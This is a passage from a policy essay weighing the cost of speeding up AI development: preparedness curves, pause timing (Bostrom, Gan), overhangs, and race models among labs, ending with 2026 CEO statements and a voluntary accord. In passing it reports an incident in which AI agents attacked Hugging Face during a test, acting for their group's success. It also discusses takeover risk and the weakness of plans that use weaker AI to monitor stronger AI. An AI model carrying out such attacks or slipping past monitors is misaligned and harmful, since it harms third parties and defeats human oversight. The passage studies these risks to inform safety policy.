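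Hubinger's "above 10%" is compatible with almost any curve. If he expected superintelligence soon, gave the world less than a 20% chance of being ready, and thought an unready world was certain to go extinct, he would have to put the risk of extinction above 80%. His lower figure may mean that he thinks an unready world usually survives, that he expects superintelligence later, or that he did not want to name a higher figure. If unreadiness adds only 12 points of risk, a lost month at month 15 adds 0.3 points on the two-year curve instead of 1.2.

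Coxon and Hubinger hardly disagree about how ready the companies are, yet one left and the other stayed. They differ on whether a careful company does enough good to justify taking part in the race. They have not publicly disagreed about the value of a month.

### Not knowing which curve is right

Someone unsure how long preparation takes should average the two curves, weighted by how likely each is. If they are equally likely, losing a month lowers expected readiness by about 1.25 points if AGI comes in month 15, and by 0.3 points if it comes in month 84. Almost all of the 1.25 points comes from the chance that preparation takes only two years.

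How high that chance must be for short timelines to raise the cost depends on the kind of acceleration:

- A one-off gain, such as the effect of a funding round, costs more under short timelines if there is at least a 19% chance that two years is enough.
- A lasting percentage speed-up, which removes fewer days when AGI is near, costs more under short timelines only if that chance is at least 57%.

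For someone who sees a one-in-three chance that two years is enough, a one-off gain of a month therefore does more harm when AGI is near, while a lasting 1% speed-up does more harm when AGI is far off. The one-off gain reduces readiness by 0.84 points with AGI at month 15 and by 0.39 points at month 84. The lasting speed-up reduces it by 0.13 points at month 15 and by 0.33 points at month 84.

The value of a month depends on the spread of the estimate, s, as well as its midpoint. For someone who expects preparation to take about ten years, doubling s from 18 to 36 raises the value of a month at month 15 from 0.016 points to about 0.14, because the chance of being ready by then rises from 0.3% to 5%. The value at month 84 hardly changes. Such a person therefore has good reason to think that a month makes no difference in early 2028 only if they are confident in the ten-year estimate.

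The arrival date is uncertain too. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli warns that people are updating too quickly on METR's findings, which concern only AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to TED-AI, which might require data from outside AI research that is slow to gather. If Tadepalli is right, arrival at month 84 deserves more weight than recent forecasts give it, and the cost of a lost month depends more on whether preparation takes closer to ten years or two.

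### Months that could win a pause

Oddly, the ten-year curve seems to imply that the people most worried about alignment should think losing a month before 2028 hardly matters, since the world will be unready either way. Most of them don't think this, because they want the remaining months for something other than alignment research.

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Jurkovic thinks that in a substantial share of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during takeoff, avoiding catastrophe requires aggressive pacing or a pause within 6–12 months of his November 2026 post. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6–12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

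On this view, the value of a month is the extra chance of a pause multiplied by what the pause would achieve. Suppose that preparation needs ten years and that a pause would move AGI from month 15 to month 120, raising the chance of being ready from 0.3% to 50%. If one more month of campaigning makes such a pause 2 percentage points likelier, it adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of being ready, around 60 times what the same month would add through research alone. Even if it made the pause only 0.1 percentage points likelier, it would add three times as much as research.

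Jurkovic's advice also separates the kinds of preparation that can pay off in time from those that cannot. He thinks most people in AI safety without technical jobs are doing work that will not pay off within 6–12 months, so a lost month would take little from them. He would have them do one of three things:

- persuade the companies to pace or pause without waiting for government
- lobby California for a law or executive order that does the same
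- lobby Congress and the president, if an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face happens within six months.

He recommends that technical people outside the companies measure AI progress and how companies divide their computing power, since a pause would need those measurements, and that they investigate incidents for evidence of risk. He would still have some researchers work on alignment and control in case superintelligence does come soon.

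Extra time would not help all of these routes equally. The federal route needs a serious incident first, so an extra month without one would not bring a vote closer. Persuading a company or drafting a state law takes time, so a faster frontier does more damage to those efforts. How much more depends on the chance that campaigners succeed. If no amount of campaigning would produce a pause in 2027, the extra month is worth only the research done in it.

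### Is a month saved in 2027 worth more than one saved in 2035?

Forethought's note addresses the related question of when a given effort does the most good. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline is the true one. The common argument is that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people are working on them and the risk of an AI takeover is higher.

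The note accepts both facts but argues that they leave out a good deal. On a longer timeline, funding, the number of researchers and knowledge of the problem can all grow before the critical period. The effective altruism community, which funds much of AI safety, has grown by about 10–25% a year. At that pace it would be 2.6 to 9 times as large after ten years, so losing the final month before AGI in 2036 would remove far more work than losing a month now. Each person's work might be less valuable by then, since governments and other funders would have taken up many of the best opportunities.

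Takeoff would also probably be slower on a longer timeline. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover use trusted, weaker AI to monitor stronger AI, and these plans work less well when capabilities jump. The note concludes that takeover risk is probably lower on longer timelines, though it adds that today's models understand human values well because they learn from human writing, and that whatever replaces them might be harder to align.

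Its most original point concerns what a reduction in risk is worth. Avoiding a takeover matters more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Two Forethought researchers each estimated how good that future would be if full automation of AI research came by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They multiplied their chances of avoiding:

- extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources
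- other global catastrophes, such as war or an engineered pandemic
- a future in which too few people have good values
- failures to reflect on those values or to cooperate.

One researcher's results were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 for the three dates, on a scale where 1 is a near-best future. The other's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The first researcher's values are three to five times higher, but both rate 2035 highest. Shorter timelines score lower mainly because a sudden takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and longer ones mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, are more likely to be in the lead.

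By these figures, someone choosing between the two cases should favour working on 2027 only if they can reduce takeover risk by about 29–54% more there than in 2035. According to the note, well-placed researchers and policymakers who can start at once may meet that condition, but donors probably do not. The note's overall guess is that work against takeover does the most good on timelines of 2–10 years.

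Leverage measures what one more person's effort achieves, while the harm from acceleration is everyone's combined loss, so the two can differ. But the adjustment for the value of the future applies to both. It makes a percentage point of takeover risk in 2027 worth 22–35% less than one in 2035. In the example above, this raises the chance at which a one-off acceleration does more harm under short timelines from 19% to between 23% and 26%. For a lasting speed-up, the threshold rises from 57% to between 63% and 67%. The correction is small compared with the dispute over how long preparation takes. Forethought's researchers would not rely on it heavily either, since they called many of their inputs guesses and said that a slightly different model, or doing the exercise on another day, could have ranked short timelines first.

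For work on what happens if humanity keeps control, such as preventing coups, the note tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more. That work matters only if there is no takeover, and the researchers think takeover is less likely when AGI comes late. A lab that brings AGI forward from 2045 therefore also takes time from people trying to improve a future that the world is fairly likely to reach. The readiness curve omits this loss because it measures only the chance of avoiding disaster.

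## Does it matter when the speed is added?

The readiness curve depends only on when AGI arrives, so on that curve a month lost in 2023 does as much harm as a month lost in 2027. There are two reasons to doubt this. Speed added early may partly cancel itself out before AGI arrives, and researchers may learn much more from a month with nearly finished systems than from a month with weak ones.

### The overhang argument

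An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or known methods that developers could quickly turn into more capable AI. If labs hold back while chipmakers keep producing, the stock grows, and capabilities jump when the labs resume. On this argument, a lab that speeds up today uses some of the stock early, so later progress is slower and more gradual, and the lab brings AGI forward by less than it seems to.

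Christiano used the argument to defend his work on RLHF. Without that work, he wrote, people would have underestimated language models for longer, "leading to faster and more abrupt change later". Conjecture replied that nobody can remove an overhang without advancing capabilities. For example, once chain-of-thought prompting became widely known, labs began training models to reason that way, and the models improved. Conjecture added that no theory can predict which abilities are safe in which models, so a method harmless in one model may be dangerous in its successor.

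Conjecture is right that using up an overhang raises capabilities now. Whether it also brings AGI forward depends on how much slower later progress becomes, and the offset needs two things:

- Compute has to grow at the same pace whatever the lab does. If faster progress attracts money for more chips, as it did after ChatGPT, the lab refills the stock it has just used.
- Enough time has to pass before AGI for slower progress to cancel the early gain.

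Short timelines make the condition on compute easier to meet. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. If AGI is 15 months away, most of the chips labs use to reach it must come from existing orders and construction projects. If AGI is ten years away, investors have time to respond to an impressive product by funding new factories.

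But short timelines leave less time for an early gain to fade. Nobody has measured how fast such gains fade. If a new method puts the field 30 days ahead and half of the remaining gain disappears each year, about 13 days are left after 15 months and less than an hour after ten years. If the gain takes three years to halve, about 22 days are left after 15 months and 3 days after ten years. The overhang argument is therefore a much weaker defence of acceleration for someone who expects AGI in early 2028 than for someone who expects it in the late 2030s.

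The argument also depends on a jump being more dangerous than a steady climb. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, simulates an 18-month takeoff that begins when AI automates software engineering and ends with TED-AI. He uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that this takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In his scenario, a lab pauses for a year at the start, its safety researchers learn nothing, and it then rushes ahead with four times as much compute. The chance of catastrophe still falls by almost five percentage points, because the lab spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead.

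That result assumes that an advance of a given size is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan notes that if faster advances are more dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk. Faster advances might well be more dangerous, given the plans to have weaker AI monitor stronger AI.

A lab also doesn't have to use an overhang to make a sudden jump in capabilities. In Gan's example, a lab that starts a year late can repeat the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. Competing labs probably wouldn't do this without a rule that binds all of them. Leicht (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a "blunder", but he is more open to pacing, which lets society choose how fast AI develops.

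### Why a late month may be worth more

Extra time is more useful to safety research when there are models worth studying. Amodei says the question about any slowdown was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He sees no good answer for 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, but he sees one now that models are strong enough to misbehave in ways worth studying. For example, the attack on Hugging Face gave researchers a real case of AI agents sacrificing themselves for the success of their group, which no 2023 model could have provided.

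Stronger models can also do some of the safety work themselves, although Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous".

Amodei's account explains why alignment research gained little from extra time in 2023, but other kinds of preparation did not need strong models. *We're not ready*, a 2023 essay on pausing AI, warned that information security alone could take years to build up. A company could have started that work immediately, and a legislature could have started drafting laws. Amodei's view also justifies his own company's decision to keep building models in 2023.

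### Bostrom's timing model

The most detailed model of when to be fast and when to be slow is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks which launch date would be best for people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

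Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The higher figure is the life expectancy of someone who keeps a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death forever. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

Waiting can be better still, because safety work lowers the risk each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait in years is:

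wait = ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)] ÷ r

- p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance.
- m is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40.
- n is the yearly death rate with it, 1/1,400.

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%. The last column, which Bostrom did not calculate, replaces ordinary deaths with the other dangers to humanity's survival. It uses McAleese's figure of 0.08 percentage points a year, derived from Ord's estimates, and assumes that an aligned superintelligence would remove these dangers.

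| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 190 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 9 years |
| 90% | 20 months | 3 years |

For people alive today, the best delay is longest when safety progress is neither slow nor very fast, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom also considers a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after AGI and an aversion to gambling with one's life. These factors change the best delays, but most remain modest.

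He then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. In Phase 1, before AGI is technically possible, safety research makes only moderate progress because researchers lack the system that will matter most. Once they have it, they get what he calls a "safety windfall", weeks or months in which they learn very quickly by testing the system and using it in their research. Progress stays fast for about another year, returns to its earlier rate for several years, and then almost stops.

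In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to hurry through Phase 1 and then pause for a few months or years before launching. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than an equal change in the date when AGI becomes possible.

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, which surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the far future. The last column of the table shows the effect of this choice. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 190 years. Bostrom acknowledged the gap when he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, writing that he had planned to cover the risk of extinction as well, but that this work "might never get done".

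Häggström's objection weakens the advice to hurry through Phase 1, because the main reason given for hurrying is ordinary deaths. It does not affect the claim that a late month is worth more than an early one, because that claim depends only on how safety research progresses.

### The case for slowing down early

Gan challenges that claim. He values a one-month pause at any point in takeoff as follows:

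value of a month = safety learned × danger still ahead − danger of keeping the current model for another month

At the start of takeoff, a one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Later pauses help less, because the models are more dangerous to keep running and what is learned during them has less danger left to prevent. From about month 16, a pause raises the chance of catastrophe.

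Gan also tested what happens if stronger models make safety research more productive. Even when its productivity tripled over the course of takeoff, the best time to pause was still the beginning. Waiting was clearly better only if half of what researchers learned early also stopped being useful for later models. In that case, the best 12-month pause started in month 9 and lowered the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start.

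Bostrom puts all of the AI risk at a single launch, so a lab loses nothing by leaving its safety work until just before then. In Gan's model, the risk instead builds up throughout takeoff, because an AI can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it for research. The attack on Hugging Face fits Gan's model better, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Gan's numbers are judgements, though, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

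A plan to pause late also depends on stopping in time. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a popular proposal that would make a company stop only if outside auditors find its safety case for a model unconvincing. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as expected.

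In Gan's scenario, AI makes half of its gains in the last three months of takeoff. If auditors began a review at the halfway point and took 11 weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, they would finish less than two weeks before TED-AI, and by then a pause would add risk.

Westover has other reasons for slowing down now:

- Someone could steal an AI company's algorithms and use them dangerously even if the company never deployed a dangerous model.
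- A promise to stop later is hard to believe, while a company that accepts the cost of slowing now shows that it is serious.
- A pause that starts at an unpredictable moment could leave governments too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

He would start with strict temporary rules, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. He concedes that security alone does not clearly justify pausing now, because somewhat stronger AI might help companies protect their systems.

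Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it matters, a risk Westover does not discuss. He has a similar worry about warnings that are ignored without a catastrophe following. The 2023 letter was a small test of this, since the labs kept going and no catastrophe happened. Three years later Amodei, who had seen little sense in the letter's proposal, was asking the whole industry to slow down, so the early call does not seem to have made a later one impossible.

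An early slowdown can also give institutions time to arrange a longer one. Larsen and Dean think the year gained from their compute cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to set up longer-lasting rules.

Extra months are also harder to gain late in the race, because rivals are catching up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a simulation of AI pauses, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it, whether takeoff would have lasted 18 months or 36. That figure mostly follows from the model's assumptions that the rival starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up.

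The leading companies are probably closer together than that. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But a month would cover only part of the windfall he describes, and none of the year of fast progress that follows.

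### What the added speed costs in each phase

Suppose the risk from AI is 20%, and safety work cuts it by a tenth per year in Phase 1 and by nine tenths per year during the windfall. These rates are invented, but they follow the pattern of Bostrom's model. Losing a month in Phase 1 adds about 0.17 points of risk, while losing a month during the windfall adds about 3.5, or 20 times as much. A careful lab that gets a month further ahead in Phase 1 and spends that month studying its finished system reduces risk much more than it adds. If the same lab hurries during the windfall, it shortens the pause and does much more harm than it would by hurrying in Phase 1.

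Short timelines mean that little is left of the phase when added speed does less harm, and that phase may already be over. By Bostrom's definition, Phase 1 continues because nobody has built AGI. But if Amodei is right that current models are an excellent source of insight into alignment, part of the safety windfall has already started. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Gan's 18 months start when AI automates software engineering, which should happen even earlier.

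If months are already valuable, the careful lab's trade gets worse, because the month everyone loses is worth more. For comparison, Gan's model gives a rough idea of what a month of lead is worth. In it, a lab learns about 2.2 times as fast as usual if it moves its capabilities compute into safety research, and 2.7 times as fast if it moves all its compute there.

In the earlier example of a two-month lead, a month of lead had to be worth between one and four ordinary months for the push to reduce risk. A factor of 2.2 is enough if the rival does not speed up and the lab spends at least half its lead on safety. If the rival speeds up by half as much as the lab, 2.2 is enough when the lab spends all of its lead on safety, but not when it spends only half. The 2.2 figure is also generous, because the lead comes at the end of takeoff, when Gan finds that a month is worth least.

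A lab also cannot easily limit its extra speed to the period before takeoff, when speed does less harm. A researcher it hires in December 2026 will probably still be working there during takeoff. A data centre it starts building now will open between late 2027 and late 2028, which on a short timeline is during takeoff or after it. To avoid speeding up takeoff, the lab would have to commit in advance to using the data centre's chips for customers or safety research once takeoff begins.

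## Does one lab's speed make its rivals less careful?

A lab's extra speed can make AGI arrive sooner, under worse conditions, or both. The opening section counts these effects separately, with m as the time lost and r as the risk that rivals add by reacting. A rival that skips safety tests to release a model early gives the world a less safe model without bringing AGI closer. If a popular product draws money into chip factories, AGI may come sooner even if every lab tests as carefully as before.

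The LessWrong writer who judged in 2025 that Anthropic's current work shortens timelines only a little was more worried that another company openly trying to automate AI research might persuade more companies and countries to race for AGI and treat one another as enemies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how governments in such a race divert money and time from safety research, find it harder to cooperate on that research, and keep more secrets, which makes public debate harder. Officials may also accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

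*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes testing less useful. A test for dangerous capabilities prevents harm only if someone will stop when the result is bad, and racing makes companies less willing to stop.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Race models work out how far each competitor would cut corners, given what the others do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote one of the simplest. Several teams compete once to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

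- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

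When μ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. When it is small, recklessness can beat skill.

Suppose that n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and that all choose the same s. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount x:

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by x ÷ μ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or s × e. The expected gain is therefore x × s × e ÷ μ.
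3. The team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is x ÷ n.
4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n).

With μ = 2 and e = 1, three teams choose s = 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33%. With five teams, s falls to 2/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. Each extra team makes any one team less likely to win, so that team has less reason to worry about causing a disaster if it wins.

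Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by L. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − L, which is also roughly its expected score if it does so. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s × e is no more than L. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as L ÷ e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

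The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that information about the teams' positions makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is almost level with a rival has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team without that information has to allow for the chance that it would win comfortably without doing so. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With two teams and full information, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

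### More firms, and when money helps

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the chance of doom but delay AGI. The model therefore covers both AGI arriving sooner and AGI arriving under worse conditions.

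If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the arrival of AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

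Whether more money makes the race safer also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. With few firms, it can also lower the chance of doom, because each firm has enough to pay for safety as well as speed, but in a crowded market it raises that chance. Investing in a careful lab could therefore make a race of three safer and a race of ten more dangerous, though the model's result is about resources for every firm, not for one. Nobody has worked out whether the real industry is above or below the critical number.

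Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness. All competitors end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the most reckless one. If that were right, a careful lab could speed up without making its rivals less careful, and r would be about zero. The two models disagree about the direction of the effect of adding competitors, so "more competitors means less safety" is not a settled result.

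### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents a numerical model of a race among three labs, using the same 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe as Gan's work on pauses. Each lab chooses what share of its compute goes to capabilities research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

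In this model, racing labs put half their compute into research. At that level, a lab that finishes one month sooner adds about 2.75% to the hazard, which for small amounts is roughly the chance that everybody loses everything. It gains about 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize and 0.25% from receiving it a month earlier. These gains equal the added hazard, so the lab has no reason to change its speed.

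The other two labs face the same extra 2.75% of hazard, and the lab that caused it ignores their loss, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Together, the three labs lose about 8.25% when one saves a month. If a common rule changed all three labs' timing equally, nobody's odds of winning would change, and the only gain from speed would be the 0.25%. The labs would then do better by slowing down until another month of delay removed no more than 0.25% of hazard.

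| Case | Compute for capabilities research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

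The 69 months amount to a near halt in research. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that spends almost nothing on capabilities still reaches AGI eventually. Gan also counts only the labs' own profits, leaving out other people's losses from a catastrophe and gains from earlier AI. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

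Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had not reacted, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab no longer adding danger. The rivals' takeoff lasts about 20 months instead of 18.

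The effect of small changes matters more for marginal acceleration. In Gan's model, whether a small speed-up by one lab makes its rivals faster or slower depends on how large the prize is relative to each company's value without it. With three labs, the rivals speed up if the prize is more than three times that value and slow down if it is less. Gan's baseline sets the ratio at exactly three, so the rivals do not respond. With two labs they always speed up, and with four they speed up only if the prize is more than eight times that value. The sign of this part of r therefore depends on a ratio that Gan assumes and nobody has measured.

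Gan's model fixes safety research at 5% of compute, so rival labs cannot respond to a faster lab by cutting it. The model therefore shows how one lab's speed affects its rivals' speed, but not how it affects their care. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, teams can change only their precautions.

### When rivals watch each other

In the models so far, each lab chooses once, but real labs can see what the others do and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and public preparation, advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

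If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing by both firms is not stable, and they can settle into pacing, moving forward only as fast as safety does. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one worked case, the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, then races again once the rival catches up. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down loses it only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm would still not do so unless it expected the rival to slow down too.

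In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can develop models in private and reveal them later can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so it gains more by cheating. *Racing to the Precipice* found the opposite, that knowledge of rivals raised the danger. The results differ because teams that compete once can use information only to judge how much to cut corners, while firms in a continuing race can also use it to punish cheating. Frontier labs compete repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide. By that model, the amount Anthropic had to hide in METR's November assessment is a concern, whatever the reason for hiding it.

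Gan goes further and considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in the model all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. He notes that real publication is late and incomplete, and would also reach foreign rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which danger does not restrain the players. The risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so even an enormous risk deters nobody. This is the extreme case of Dziuda's point about dropping out. Fudenberg and Koh get a different answer because a firm in their model can lower the risk by pausing, provided the other firm does not race past it.

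### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people recruited online play a simple race game in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units.

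A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race, and this was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants facing a 90% maximum did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The findings the researchers emphasise come from a later search for other patterns.

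The clearest result is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

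In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people take fewer risks without one.

### If the careful lab pulls ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the effect of a careful lab's speed depends on where it starts. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, e = 1, and the leading lab has a capability of 1. If a careful lab is at 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the careful lab catches up to 0.8, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. When they are level, neither takes any precautions. The careful lab has to reach 1.4, as far ahead as it was behind, before the risk falls back to 60%, and further gains reduce it below that.

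By this reasoning, speeding up a careful lab that is well ahead makes r negative, while speeding up one that is slightly behind does the most harm. If the leading American labs are within a month or two of each other, they are near the dangerous middle. In the model, any lab that is barely ahead and insists on high safety also loses to a less careful rival. The model leaves out the benefit of a leader that would choose safety for its own sake, which the accounting includes separately in g.

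However, the model includes only the winner's mistakes. If AI can do serious harm before AGI, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests, the behaviour of trailing labs matters too. A careful lab that pulls ahead may then become safer while making its rivals more reckless.

The experiment suggests that how a lab gets ahead may matter more than the size of its lead, since participants responded more clearly to their opponent's last move than to their own position. A lab that gets ahead by visibly shortening its tests encourages others to do the same, while one that stays ahead despite a visible sacrifice, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, gives its rivals less reason to skimp. This extrapolates from strangers playing for small sums to companies with boards and investors, so it deserves little weight by itself.

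### The test of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four competing AI developers said within nine hours of each other that progress should slow (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., as did Hassabis at 7 p.m., adding that the details still needed work.

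The race models can explain this. In Gan's model, every lab would be better off if all of them slowed, but none gains by slowing alone. A rational chief executive would therefore keep racing while asking for a rule that binds every lab. Bueno de Mesquita made the same point to UChicago Harris in June, three months before the statements, when he said that calls for regulation need not be public-spirited, because common limits relieve firms of the pressure to trade safety for speed.

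David Sacks, a former Trump official, offered a less flattering explanation. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that a refusal would show their statements to be an election ploy or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they regulate. But a refusal would not show that, because sincere executives would refuse too. By Gan's figures, a lab that slowed down alone would give up most of its chance of the prize and gain about a quarter of the safety that a common rule would provide.

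When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman quickly called the step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is the Race to the Top working as Amodei describes it, with a negative r. But embedded evaluators slow a lab down only a little, and a measure that slowed it a lot would be a harder test of whether rivals follow.

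It is also hard to know how much of the agreement was due to Anthropic's example. Jacob Coxon had resigned from the company four days earlier with his warning about extinction, members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections, and OpenAI was still dealing with the attack on Hugging Face. All four labs faced these pressures at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk of disaster makes pacing easier to sustain, which fits the timing. But they wrote the paper partly in response to Amodei's essay, so the fit is not an independent test of the model.

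The promise to slow down had still not become a limit on speed when the companies signed a formal document on 29 September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence joined Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it is voluntary. According to Gan, it asks each company for four things:

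- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they behave
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results.

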